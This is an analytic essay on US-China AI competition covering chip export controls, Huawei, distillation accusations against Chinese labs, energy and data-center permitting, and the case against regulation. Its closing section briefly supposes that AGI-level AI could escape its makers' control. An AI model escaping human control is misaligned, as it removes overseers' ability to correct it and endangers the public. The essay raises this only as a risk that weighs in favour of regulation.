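Jensen Huang starts from the same premise. "America must win the global AI competition," he told the Senate Banking Committee in his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* on December 3, 2026. But his first principle for winning was that the world should build its AI infrastructure on American technology.

The argument depends on software. Most AI developers write programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and if they switch to another company's chips they have to rewrite and retest a lot of code. A chip becomes more useful as more people write software for it. Huang has often said about half of the world's AI researchers are in China. If they cannot buy American chips, they will write software for Huawei's, which will make Huawei's chips more useful to everyone else. Chinese open models may then run best on Chinese hardware, and a government in Southeast Asia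 that wants a cheap model will have a reason to buy Huawei's chips along with it. So a ban would first give Huawei a protected market at home and then help it sell abroad.

David Sacks made much the same argument from the White House about countries such as the Gulf states, saying that China would supply them if America refused. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, applied it to China itself. In July 2025, he said the aim was to sell the Chinese enough chips to get their developers "addicted" to the American technology stack.

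The two camps disagree about less than their language suggests. Amodei wants democracies to share chips freely, so he doesn't object to Nvidia's sales to Germany or Japan. Su accepts controls on the best chips. Huang told the senators that America should get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than anyone else. They mainly disagree about selling China chips that are a generation or so behind the best. The H200, for example, belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, and the more powerful Blackwell generation had already replaced it when Trump approved the H200's sale to China.

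#### Huang on China winning

In November 2025, Huang told the *Financial Times* that "China is going to win the AI race", citing its cheaper energy and lighter regulation. Within hours, Nvidia published a softer statement in which he said that China was "nanoseconds behind America" and that it was vital for America to win by "racing ahead and winning developers worldwide".

The clarification changed his forecast, but the two remarks support the same policy. Whether China is about to win or is only just behind, the controls have not held it back much, and America loses little by relaxing them. The second version also supplies a finish line that the first one lacked, and it happens to be the one that Nvidia's sales help to reach. (The companies' financial interests are a separate subject, but they are hard to miss here.)

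When Huang said China was "nanoseconds behind," he was talking about AI in general. Amodei's claim two months later that China was several years behind was about its ability to produce frontier chips in large numbers, so both claims can be true.

Huang was more careful in December 2026. He had resigned as chief executive in November and got the job back the same month, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy*. His written statement did not ask for permission to sell to China, and he stressed that the government sets policy. In May 2025 he had said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting Nvidia's AI chips, but he now told senators, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

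He was in a poor position to argue for sales that day, because the senators had called him in to explain the smuggling, Nvidia's business with a Singapore company called Megaspeed, and his undisclosed relationship with one of its former executives. The case for selling depends on market share as the measure of success, and the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, opened by rejecting that measure, saying that the race was "not simply about market share" (Hendrix's transcript of the hearing, 2026).

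### What Washington and Beijing decided

American policy has followed each side in turn. The Trump administration halted H20 sales to China in 2025, then lifted the ban three months later (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). Trump met Xi Jinping in South Korea that October, and in December he said Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers. The licensing change followed in January 2026.

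AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that this followed months of lobbying by Huang. Washington then approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. By that point, Washington had largely accepted the case for selling.

Beijing then restricted imports of the H200 to reduce China's dependence on American technology. Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026. But on November 17 Colette Kress, who was running the company in Huang's absence, said it was no longer shipping them and had no current plans to. She did not explain why. Earlier that month Reuters had reported that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports.

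In the same week, the administration moved back toward controls. The rule it published on November 19 requires exporters to get a license before supplying advanced chips to data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS also added a license requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries because of the risk that chips would be diverted, but it exempted customers that are American companies or belong to one.

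The government has not really chosen between the two arguments. In one sentence of its press release about the rule, BIS says that it wants to promote the worldwide adoption of American technology and to stop others from exploiting that technology to threaten national security. The rule closed an indirect route to American chips ten months after the government had opened a direct one.

### Are chips what China lacks?

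The best evidence that chips are the bottleneck comes from the people who need them, including Liang Wenfeng, who has said that chip bans are DeepSeek's problem. Chinese companies' demand for computing power is growing, and AsiaOne reports that several large internet firms each obtained about 10,000 H200s in recent months. These firms would presumably have taken more if they could.

However, if the export controls were meant to prevent China from building models that rival American ones, they have failed. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it ranked above most of the models OpenAI and Anthropic were offering, according to ChinaTechNews' *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026).

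But a chip shortage may affect a company's best model less than the rest of its work. A developer with few chips can train an excellent model by using most of them for one big training run, but that leaves fewer for experiments, serving customers and running many AI agents at once. Amodei describes the AI he expects as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and in *Policy on the AI Exponential* he imagines 100 million of them, with 10 million working on weapons and another 10 million on drones. If the advantage comes from the number of geniuses, a country with an equally good model and a tenth of the chips would have a tenth as many. This seems to me the more defensible form of his claim, and comparing the two countries' best models cannot test it.

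Some chips also get past the controls. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Huang's admission confirms that smuggling happens, but not its scale. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) examines what the hearing left unanswered. Even the top of the CNAS range is well short of the millions of chips that Amodei thinks China would need. He was probably wrong if he thought smuggling would stay in the tens of thousands, but his larger claim, that nobody can smuggle enough chips to build the most powerful AI, has held up so far.

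The chips in Hong Kong are a bigger problem for his argument. In January 2025 he wrote that well-enforced export controls were "the only thing" that could prevent China from getting millions of chips. By November 2026 Beijing itself was keeping 600,000 chips out of the mainland, 12 times as many as DeepSeek reportedly had when it built R1. American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so under that law the chips are already in China. He could reply that Beijing may let them into the mainland at any time, and that Washington could do little to stop it once they were in Hong Kong.

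### Distillation as an argument for controls

American labs also point to distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, to explain how Chinese companies build such good models with so few chips. The technique is common in the industry, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had done so. Amodei took no position on this in his essay that month, and attributed R1 to talented engineers and a fairly good supply of chips.

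A year later, in February 2026, his own company made the accusation. Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It argued that people wrongly take Chinese labs' rapid progress as evidence that export controls don't work, when some of that progress comes from American models. It added that distillation on this scale requires advanced chips, so the controls limit it too.

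The Trump administration has taken up the complaint. A White House memo from April 2026 calls industrial-scale distillation "adversarial", and the Treasury secretary has threatened Chinese labs with sanctions. After the release of Kimi K3, supporters of open models blamed Anthropic for turning the government against them. ChinaTechNews reports that Amodei answered that he had nothing against open models but objected to selling chips to China.

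Anthropic's accusation could be entirely true and still be a weak argument for chip controls. Companies distill partly because it saves computing power, so if it works well, a Chinese lab needs fewer chips to keep up. The obvious remedy is to stop the fraudulent accounts, which a chip ban does not do. The argument also makes the controls hard to judge, because its supporters can cite weak Chinese models as evidence that the controls work and strong ones as evidence of copying that calls for tighter controls. Resolving this would require showing how much worse the Chinese models would be without distillation, and no outsider has the data to do that.

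DeepSeek answered the earlier charge in material published with its *Nature* paper on R1 in September 2025. It said that it had trained the underlying model on ordinary web pages and e-books and had not deliberately included text generated by OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that some of the web pages contained such text, so its model may have learned from OpenAI's indirectly. This denial covers only deliberate copying in one model and does not address what Anthropic alleged five months later. The three companies do not seem to have answered that allegation in comparable detail.

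### Do bans build up Huawei?

Nvidia has lost customers in China. Huang said in May 2025 that its share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years, and by October he put it at zero. Some of those customers went to Huawei, which could then spend the money on better chips. To that extent, Huang is right that the ban helped create a competitor.

It is less clear that China would have stayed with Nvidia without the controls. Beijing was already putting large sums into its own chip industry in 2014, eight years before the first AI chip controls. But companies like Alibaba and Tencent had little reason to buy an inferior Chinese chip while they could get Nvidia's, so the controls gave Huawei willing customers, which subsidies alone had not done.

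But Huawei also has to make enough chips. Jeffrey Kessler, an American export official, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, a third of the number of H200s now in Hong Kong. In December 2025, McGuire forecast that Huawei's total output of AI computing power, as a share of Nvidia's, would fall from about 5% in 2025 to about 2% in 2027 because Nvidia was improving faster. McGuire supports the controls, but his forecast relies largely on Huawei's published plans.

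Huawei can make up for some of this with clever engineering and a lot of electricity. Its CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 Huawei chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that it outperformed Nvidia's 72-chip equivalent while using about four times the power. That trade-off suits China, which has plenty of power stations, but each system needs hundreds of chips that Huawei struggles to make.

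A ban on selling chips sends customers to Huawei, while a ban on selling chipmaking tools makes it harder for Huawei to supply them. Huang's argument is about the chip ban, and Amodei has consistently asked for both. If the controls on tools hold, Huawei may have plenty of customers but be unable to supply them. If those controls fail, the chip ban will look much worse in hindsight, because it will have given Huawei a large market just as it became able to supply it.

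### Does selling create dependence?

The administration has tried selling twice, and neither attempt has made China noticeably more dependent. After it let Nvidia resume selling the H20 to China in July 2025, Chinese regulators questioned the company about possible security flaws in the chip and discouraged companies from buying it. The *Financial Times* reported that Lutnick's remark about getting Chinese customers addicted had offended officials in Beijing.

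Much the same happened with the H200. Days after Trump approved the sales in December 2025, Sacks said in a Bloomberg interview that China was rejecting the chips because it wanted semiconductor independence. This was quite a concession from someone who had been one of the strongest supporters of selling American technology abroad. Beijing later let some H200s in, apparently enough to help its biggest internet companies but too few to take the market away from Huawei.

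This result is awkward for both sides. Chinese companies want Nvidia's chips, as Huang says, but their government decides how many they can have. If the government admits American chips only when Chinese ones run short, China gets the computing power without coming to depend on American technology.

America has also been an unreliable supplier. Within a year it banned the H20, allowed it again, took a share of the revenue and then approved a stronger chip. A Chinese company deciding whose software to build on for the next ten years would have to consider that this president or the next might cut it off again. Selling chips would probably create more dependence if buyers could count on the supply, but Washington would then have to give up the threat of stopping it, which is the main benefit of that dependence.

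Even if all this came too late and China would have stayed with Nvidia had the United States not imposed controls in 2022, as Huang might argue, it does not follow that selling H200s now would bring the customers back. His case is much stronger in countries like Indonesia and Brazil, where governments have no domestic equivalent of Huawei to protect and might choose either American or Chinese systems. The November 2026 rule makes American chips harder to buy in both countries.

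Whether the US should sell chips to China depends a lot on how soon powerful AI arrives. If it takes two years, Huawei cannot catch up in time, and every chip Nvidia sells to China adds to what Chinese labs can do when it arrives. If it takes fifteen, a few hundred thousand old H200s will be irrelevant, and it will matter a great deal whether the world's developers write software for Nvidia's chips or Huawei's. Amodei's window of three to five years is closer to the first scenario. On that timetable, the case for withholding chips is stronger, mainly because the sales have not created the dependence on American chips that was supposed to justify them.

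## Energy, data centers and government money as answers to China

AI chips need electricity, and China builds power plants much faster than the United States. Jensen Huang gave cheap energy as one of his two reasons when he predicted in November 2025 that China would win the AI race. Executives disagree about selling chips to China, but they mostly agree that America must build more power plants and data centers, and that the government should help.

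American AI executives argue that better AI takes more computing power, which takes more data centers and electricity. They say China adds electricity capacity several times as fast as the United States. American companies are willing to build what they need, they say, but permits, grid connections and equipment shortages hold them up for years. They therefore want the government to speed up permits, help pay for the grid and buy more AI for its own use.

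The American delays are real, and the companies document them well. The comparison with China gets more attention but proves much less.

### Four executives before the Senate

On May 8, 2025, Sam Altman, Lisa Su, Microsoft's president Brad Smith and Michael Intrator testified before the Senate Commerce Committee. Intrator runs CoreWeave, which rents computing power to AI developers. According to the committee's official record, *Winning the AI Race* (2025), the chairman, Ted Cruz, opened by saying that America had to beat China. He later asked each witness which country was ahead.

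All four executives said America was ahead, at least in their own part of the business. Altman thought the lead was "not a huge amount of time", and Smith expected the race to stay close. Intrator said America's "Achilles heel" was building very large projects and getting power to them. He said the grid still had some spare capacity, but companies were using it up, and after that every big data center would need new power.

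Altman made the boldest claim about energy. He expects robots to make chips and network equipment ever more cheaply, so that eventually the cost of AI "will converge to the cost of energy". He told the senators he could think of no more important long-term investment for the country. (He also mentioned his work with Helion, a company developing fusion power, so OpenAI's electricity bill was not his only interest in the subject.)

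Smith said Microsoft had 872 permit applications under way in more than 40 countries when he last looked. In the United States, he said, state and local permits typically took six to nine months, while a federal wetlands permit often took 18 to 24. He also said the country would need half a million new electricians over the next decade.

Smith added that his industry would account for only 15% of the extra electricity the country would need. He meant this as a defense, since it implies that data centers are not the main cause of the coming shortage. But it also means that most of the new power plants would serve factories, cars and heating. Beating China at AI can therefore explain only a small part of the program, though there may be other excellent reasons to build the plants.

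Smith also thought the winner would be the country whose technology the rest of the world adopts, and power plants in Ohio affect that only indirectly.

### The "electron gap"

That autumn Chris Lehane (2025), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote to the White House science office that China had added 429 gigawatts of power capacity in 2024 and the United States only 51. He called the difference the "electron gap" and proposed a national target of 100 gigawatts of new capacity a year. One gigawatt can power a small American city, according to OpenAI's *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025), which had introduced the comparison between the two countries a month earlier. OpenAI's public summary of the letter, *Seizing the AI opportunity*, has the slogan "Electrons are the new oil".

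The letter names a rival, describes national stakes and asks for policies, which are all part of the test for race framing. It also sets an unusually precise target, but that target is for power plants and would not show who had won at AI.

The main figures seem sound. Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) gives similar ones from other sources. It puts the capacity China added in 2024 at over 400 gigawatts and the United States' additions at roughly a tenth of that, excluding storage. Chan told Congress that China added more than 540 gigawatts in 2025.

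One of OpenAI's percentages is wrong or at least unclear. Its September document put China's share of global electricity growth in 2024 at more than half and America's at 12%. If the 51 gigawatts America added were 12% of the world's new capacity, the world would have added 425 gigawatts, which is less than the 429 China added by itself. But 51 is 12% of 429. Either OpenAI compared America with China and labeled the result as a share of the world, or the 12% measures something else, such as growth in electricity use.

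A bigger problem is that capacity measures the most a plant can produce at one moment, and a solar farm produces nothing at night. About 80% of the capacity China added in 2025 was solar and wind.

This contrasts oddly with the Senate hearing, where Bernie Moreno of Ohio asked the witnesses whether it wasn't outrageous that 90% of America's new power generation in the previous year had been "windmills and solar panels", which he thought unreliable. He had a point, since data centers run around the clock, but any count of China's gigawatts then has to discount wind and solar too.

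### How many chips could China plug in?

China has far more electricity than its AI companies can use, even if much of its supply is left out. At the end of 2024, CoreWeave ran more than 250,000 GPUs on about 360 megawatts, which suggests that a chip needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts.

Chan reports that Huawei was expected to make 750,000 of its latest AI chips in 2026, and that Cambricon, another Chinese chipmaker, planned to deliver 500,000. If those chips need as much power as CoreWeave's, then all of them together need

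1,250,000 × 1.4 kilowatts ≈ 1.8 gigawatts,

which is about a third of 1% of the capacity China added in 2025. The 600,000 Nvidia H200s in Hong Kong would bring the total to less than 3 gigawatts.

If China's new solar and wind plants produce, on average, only a fifth of their capacity, they would still supply about 86 gigawatts, enough for some 60 million chips, without counting the other kinds of plant it built. China did not build them for AI, and most of the power will go to factories and homes. But even if these estimates are wrong by a factor of ten, China is still short of chips, and more electricity would not fix that shortage.

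The location of today's data centers supports this. Chan says that over the past four years China has added power capacity equal to the entire American grid's. Yet in May 2025 almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States, according to the Carnegie Endowment. If electricity had mattered most, China would have been ahead by then.

Cheap power helps China in one way, since Huawei's systems use extra electricity to make up for weaker chips. If Chinese factories one day produce tens of millions of AI chips, China will probably have the power to run them. The electron gap is therefore a reasonable worry for the 2030s, especially for anyone who expects the chip controls to fail.

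### What America is short of

The United States has the opposite problem, because it can get the chips but has trouble supplying the electricity to run them. Anthropic estimated in July 2025 that American AI would need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028. It expected to use a 5-gigawatt data center to train a single model in 2028. If a handful of companies did the same, training the most advanced models would take 20 to 25 gigawatts, and running models for users would take at least as much.

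Such forecasts are shaky. Anthropic itself cites a 2023 forecast that AI data centers worldwide would need only 14 to 19 gigawatts by 2028. Official forecasts also predict fast growth, but over a wide range. A US Energy Department laboratory estimated that data centers of all kinds used 4.4% of American electricity in 2023 and would use between 6.7% and 12% in 2028. The International Energy Agency, in a forecast Chan cites, estimates 426 terawatt-hours in 2030, or roughly 9%.

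Over a year, 426 terawatt-hours is an average of about 49 gigawatts. OpenAI wants the country to add about twice that, 100 gigawatts of capacity, every year. A grid needs much more capacity than its average demand, and Lehane meant the new capacity to also replace retiring plants and serve the rest of the economy. Still, OpenAI's own data-center project, Stargate, is a commitment of 10 gigawatts in total, a tenth of one year's target.

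At its current pace of 51 gigawatts a year, America would add about 200 gigawatts from 2025 through 2028, four times what Anthropic says AI needs. But the power has to be reliable, available by a certain date and in the right place. Training a model takes an enormous amount of electricity at one site, and the lines to carry it there often don't exist. American companies built 55 miles of high-voltage transmission line in 2023, compared with an average of 1,700 miles a year in the early 2010s. A new power plant typically waits four to six years for permission to connect to the grid.

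All of this would be true even if China stopped building power plants. Developers who cannot get power for data centers in the United States have more obvious places to build than China. The Carnegie Endowment notes that Gulf states are offering energy and capital to attract them. Building a data center full of Nvidia chips in Abu Dhabi instead of the United States would mean less work for American construction workers, and perhaps a security risk, but it would not put China ahead.

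### Faster permits

Anthropic's timetable shows why companies are in a hurry. Building a gigawatt-scale data center could take up to two years, so one due to open by 2028 needs its permits by 2026. On this timetable, projects still without permits in December 2026 are too late to open by 2028.

Chinese construction permits typically take three to six months, according to Anthropic, because the national government sets deadlines and local officials depend on land and building projects for revenue. Many officials also skip environmental reviews or don't enforce the rules. Anthropic says America should not copy this system. The comparison is therefore of limited use, since some of China's speed comes from practices Anthropic would not want American officials to adopt.

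Its main proposal is to let companies build on federal land, where state and local zoning rules don't apply. They would need a federal environmental review instead, which the government could speed up by assessing the general effects of data centers before anyone chooses a site. Anthropic thinks the executive branch could do nearly all of this without Congress.

Anthropic considers state and local zoning especially burdensome and would replace it with federal review, but Smith testified that a federal permit was Microsoft's biggest delay. They may both be right, since Smith was describing Microsoft's own data centers and Anthropic relied partly on a survey of wind and solar developers. Anthropic also suggests choosing sites away from wetlands. "Cut red tape" covers several different reforms, and one that helps a solar farm in Nevada may not help a data center in Wisconsin.

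### Public money

OpenAI also wants public money, which slow permits alone don't justify. Lehane asked the White House to extend a tax credit for chip factories to grid equipment, AI servers and AI data centers. Under a heading about countering China, he proposed grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers. He also proposed a national reserve of copper, aluminum and other materials, and a "Classified Stargate", secure data centers for government AI that private investors and the government would build together. OpenAI cited the electron gap again in a separate submission, this time to argue that American scientists need more computing power.

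The case for helping manufacturers is fairly good. Lehane says buyers often wait more than two years for critical equipment, and a transformer maker may not want to build a factory for a boom that could end before the factory opens. By lending the company money, the government would share that risk.

A tax credit for data centers is harder to defend. In the same letter, Lehane says OpenAI was on course to secure its full $500 billion commitment to Stargate by the end of 2025, ahead of schedule, so investors did not seem reluctant. Subsidizing data centers would also increase demand for transformers, which are already scarce.

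Shortly after OpenAI sent the letter, its finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government could "backstop the guarantee that allows the financing to happen" in data-center deals. Taxpayers would have covered some of the losses if the borrowers failed to pay. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that she soon backed away from the idea and that White House officials indicated they were not considering it. Lehane's letter had not gone that far, since its loan guarantees were for manufacturers. But the China argument could have been used equally well to support Friar's idea. That is one reason to be wary of the argument, which makes AI infrastructure sound vital without showing which costs the public should bear.

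### The "AGI Manhattan Project" of 2017

Altman was using China to ask for public money long before AI executives began talking about energy. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in the *New Yorker* in 2026 that, beginning in 2017, he repeatedly told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". He said OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up.

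When officials asked for his source, he replied, "I've heard things," according to Futurism's retelling in *Mutual AI Destruction*. One official looked into it and concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Kanchwala (2026) adds in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* that intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a project.

Altman reportedly claimed that China had a secret crash program to build AGI. He may have been sincerely alarmed, since China did publish a national AI plan in 2017, but a public plan to lead the world by 2030 is very different from the program he described.

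Altman's comparison of AI with the atomic bomb was also older than his concern about China. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Marantz describes an email from May 2015 in which Altman told Elon Musk that the world needed a Manhattan Project for AI. Marantz says the enemy in these comparisons was China when the subject was national security and Google when it was business.

Nobody could check what Altman had heard. The electron gap is a more respectable argument because anyone can look up how many power plants China has built.

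### Selling AI to the Pentagon

Palantir and Scale AI wanted the government as a customer. Both pushed for a larger Pentagon AI budget to counter China, according to Transformer. Alex Karp of Palantir argued that either "we own AI" or China and Russia will. Alexandr Wang, then at Scale, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. He was presumably comparing government or military spending, since American companies far outspend Chinese ones.

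The Defense Department's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale's $249 million deal came in 2022, during this growth. Palantir's $10 billion is a ceiling and is more than five times the Pentagon's whole AI request for 2024, so it must cover several years or a lot of work besides AI.

The two companies stood to gain, but others were asking too. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, a federal commission chaired by former Google chief Eric Schmidt, recommended that the Pentagon spend five times as much on AI. Transformer points out that industry insiders filled many of the commission's seats.

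Talk of a race fits military spending better than it fits data centers. Private investors will pay for a data center if they expect customers, but only a government will buy a system for choosing targets, and how much it needs depends on what its rivals have. That is an argument for buying military AI, but not for buying it from a particular company. The size of China's budget is not evidence of whether Palantir's or Scale's products were worth the money.

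### Aschenbrenner's essay and his fund

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, combined the energy argument with the military one. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the Chinese Communist Party would come to recognize the importance of AGI and wrote that "the free world's very survival is at stake". He proposed a trillion-dollar expansion of American computing power and electricity.

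Shortly afterward he launched a hedge fund, Situational Awareness LP, which invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centers. Transformer reported in 2026 that the fund was said to manage more than $1.5 billion. Its investments should do well if Washington follows his advice.

This doesn't show that he was insincere. He published the forecast before he started the fund, and people who believe their own forecasts often bet on them. But the fund's success would be weak evidence that he was right about China, because it makes money if Americans build a great many data centers, even if Beijing has no interest in AGI.

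### Opposition to data centers

Political opposition also limits American data centers. The Carnegie Endowment lists it among the tightening domestic constraints, along with grid capacity and permitting rules. Opponents can use state and local zoning, which Anthropic counts among the most common reasons energy projects fail.

Higher electricity bills are one concern. At the Senate hearing, John Curtis of Utah asked Altman how to protect ordinary customers from the cost of the new demand. Altman said the best way was to generate much more power, which he hoped would lower prices for everyone. Anthropic wants developers, not households, to pay for new transmission lines. Lehane says OpenAI designs its data centers to use less electricity when the grid is under strain. These answers are sensible, but new power plants take years to build, and households with higher bills want help sooner.

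Some of the industry's allies have blamed China for opposition to data centers. Doug Kelly runs the American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, which is itself building data centers. Earlier in 2026 he claimed that a coordinated Chinese propaganda campaign aimed to persuade Americans to stop building data centers. He said that lawmakers who called for more regulation, such as Senator Bernie Sanders, were "walking right into it".

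In the remarks that Transformer quotes, Kelly offers no evidence that China is secretly campaigning against data centers. He was responding to a Capitol Hill panel where Sanders and two Chinese scientists called for international cooperation on AI regulation, and a public discussion is poor evidence of a secret campaign. China could well be running one, since it would benefit from delays and propaganda is cheap. But people who live near a proposed data center may already worry about their bills and water. To show that a Chinese campaign mattered, Kelly would need to identify the accounts or organizations behind it and show that they changed people's minds.

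Local opposition also complicates Anthropic's proposal to build on federal land. The proposal would speed up projects by taking zoning decisions away from states and towns, and towns that oppose a data center are unlikely to welcome that. A president could probably override them in some places, and might cite China as the reason. But much of the suitable federal land is in the West, and companies also want data centers near customers across the country. For those, they will need the consent of local people, who may care more about their electricity bills than about the race with China.

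## Lighter regulation as the way to stay ahead

Many of the executives who want Washington to speed up power plants also want it not to regulate their models, and they often cite competition with China for both. In August 2026 David Sacks wrote that a federal agency for AI would "handicap the U.S. relative to China, which will not adopt the same constraints", according to Fortune (2026). He called it "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans wait in line for driver's licenses.

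American technology companies have argued along these lines since at least 2018. The argument has four premises:

1. America's lead over China in AI is small.
2. Rules on AI slow American companies down.
3. China will not impose similar rules on its own companies.
4. Losing the lead would do more harm than the rules would prevent.

If all four claims are true, the United States should regulate AI lightly or not at all. Marc Andreessen made the fourth claim most bluntly when he wrote, in an essay against AI safety regulation quoted by Transformer, that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance".

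### How small is the lead?

In June 2025, CIO Dive reported Sacks's estimate that America led China by three to six months. By June 2026, he thought America was "only six to nine months ahead of China" and that "every month counts", according to *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026).

These are Sacks's estimates, and other people get different numbers depending on what they measure. But if he is right, America's lead grew by about three months in a year when California and New York both passed laws that make AI developers disclose their safety procedures. Those laws are light, and chips may explain much more of the growth, so this doesn't prove that regulation is harmless, but it isn't what one would expect if every rule reduced America's lead.

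The legal scholar Gilad Abiri, who teaches at Peking University, accepts that the lead is small and thinks this is a reason not to deregulate. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the idea that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. Abiri argues that even if there is a race, deregulating would not make a country safer, partly because no lead lasts. The performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so a country that scraps its safeguards gives up lasting protection for an advantage that may be gone within a year.

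This is a good reply to anyone who expects deregulation to produce a lasting lead, but fast catching up also weakens the case for rules. If a Chinese company can release an equally capable open model a few months later, a rule that keeps a dangerous American model off the market may keep the same abilities away from criminals for only those few months. That could still be enough time to fix a lot of vulnerable software.

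### What would a 90-day review cost?

In May 2026 the White House drafted an executive order that would have let government agencies test new models for up to 90 days before release. Ninety days is about three months. Against Sacks's estimate of the lead, that is

3 ÷ 6 = one half, or 3 ÷ 9 = one third.

By his 2025 estimate, it would have equaled at least half of the lead and possibly all of it. Anyone who believes every month counts would find this alarming.

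However, the calculation assumes that the government uses all 90 days and that each day of review takes a day off the lead. The second assumption is usually wrong, because a company can train its next model while officials test the current one. Every release then comes three months late, but the delay doesn't accumulate, so a nine-month lead falls to six months and stays there. If the company had to wait for approval before starting its next model, which the draft order did not require, each review would take another three months off the lead. Two reviews would use up a six-month lead, and three would use up a nine-month one.

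How much harm the review would do also depends on which race America is in. In a race to sell AI, the release date matters, and three months without revenue could hurt. In a race to AGI, the important thing is the best model a company has internally, which its researchers can keep using during the review. The government would even get access to the model earlier than it otherwise would. So the review would do the most harm in the race for market share, but the fear of losing even a month comes mostly from the race to AGI.

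The subtraction also assumes that Chinese companies keep advancing at the same speed. If they learn partly by distilling American models, as Anthropic and OpenAI say, delaying an American release also delays their access to the model they would distill.

Reviews still have drawbacks. Sacks also predicted "long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval", and a new agency with too few experts could easily cause them. A 90-day limit does little to prevent delays if officials can keep asking for more information.

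Amodei wants far more regulation than Sacks does, but he provides some of the best evidence for worrying about badly written rules. He writes that when Anthropic commits in advance to a fixed list of requirements in its voluntary safety policy, the ones that turn out to matter very little can easily take up 95% of the work. A law is much harder to change than a policy Anthropic can rewrite itself.

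Abiri thinks good rules can even speed companies up, because companies then know what regulators expect. Much of the research he relies on is about environmental regulation, including a review that found it generally has small effects on competitiveness. These findings may not carry over to AI, because a carmaker can take years to adapt to an emissions standard without falling fatally behind, whereas Sacks measures the AI race in months. Still, the research puts some burden of proof on people who say that any rule must hurt competitiveness.

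Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticizes AI companies, agrees in *An open letter to David Sacks* that China is closing the gap but denies that American regulation is the reason. There has been very little of it, and no federal law required American companies to test their models while China caught up to within months of the United States.

### Does China leave its companies alone?

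China regulates chatbots more strictly than the United States does, at least on paper. Since August 2023, its Interim Measures for generative AI services have required any company that offers the Chinese public an AI service capable of influencing public opinion to undergo a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the government. Companies must also follow the rule on "core socialist values" and, since September 2025, label AI-generated content.

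China's rules, which require reviews before release, are much closer to licensing than anything in the White House's draft. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have all had to follow them, and they caught up anyway. Either the reviews do not slow companies much, or Chinese companies would have done even better without them.

A narrower version of the third premise is still plausible. Chinese rules mainly govern the content that models produce for the public, and they exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in China. They do not require a company to prove that its model can't help someone attack a power grid. Sacks may therefore be right that China will not adopt "the same constraints" that Amodei wants, even though it has many others.

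American executives have also used China's strictness as an argument against regulation. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. She grouped short passages of testimony by theme and found three beliefs that industry witnesses often expressed and senators took up: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies are building it to serve American values. She calls the third belief "AI nationalism".

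At one hearing Rijul Gupta, chief executive of the deepfake-detection company DeepMedia, warned senators against "adopting regulations that China has put in place". He contrasted China's state-driven approach with America's traditional reliance on the market. Sacks, however, worries that China won't adopt America's rules. Both could be right about different rules, but if we accept both arguments, no Chinese policy would count in favor of regulating American companies.

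Leach's method is good at finding such arguments but does not measure how common they were or whether they changed any senator's mind. Some senators may already have held these beliefs. The hearings also included requests for regulation. At the first one, in May 2023, Sam Altman proposed a federal agency to license the most capable models. Two years later, when Ted Cruz asked him about a European-style system of prior approval, Altman said it would be disastrous.

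The third premise may also be partly self-fulfilling. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai when the White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant at a meeting there complained that the plan's opening line on "global dominance" made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. Their opponents could presumably say that America would not adopt the same constraints.

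### Would losing the lead be worse?

The fourth premise is the most important, and it depends heavily on what America would lose by losing the race. If the winner of a race to AGI can dominate everyone else permanently, then almost any accident on the way is a smaller loss. But AI that powerful could also escape its makers' control, and a rule that made this less likely would protect America from something as bad as defeat.

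If the race is for market share, losing part of the lead would be bad for American companies, but not obviously worse than a cyberattack that shut down hospitals.

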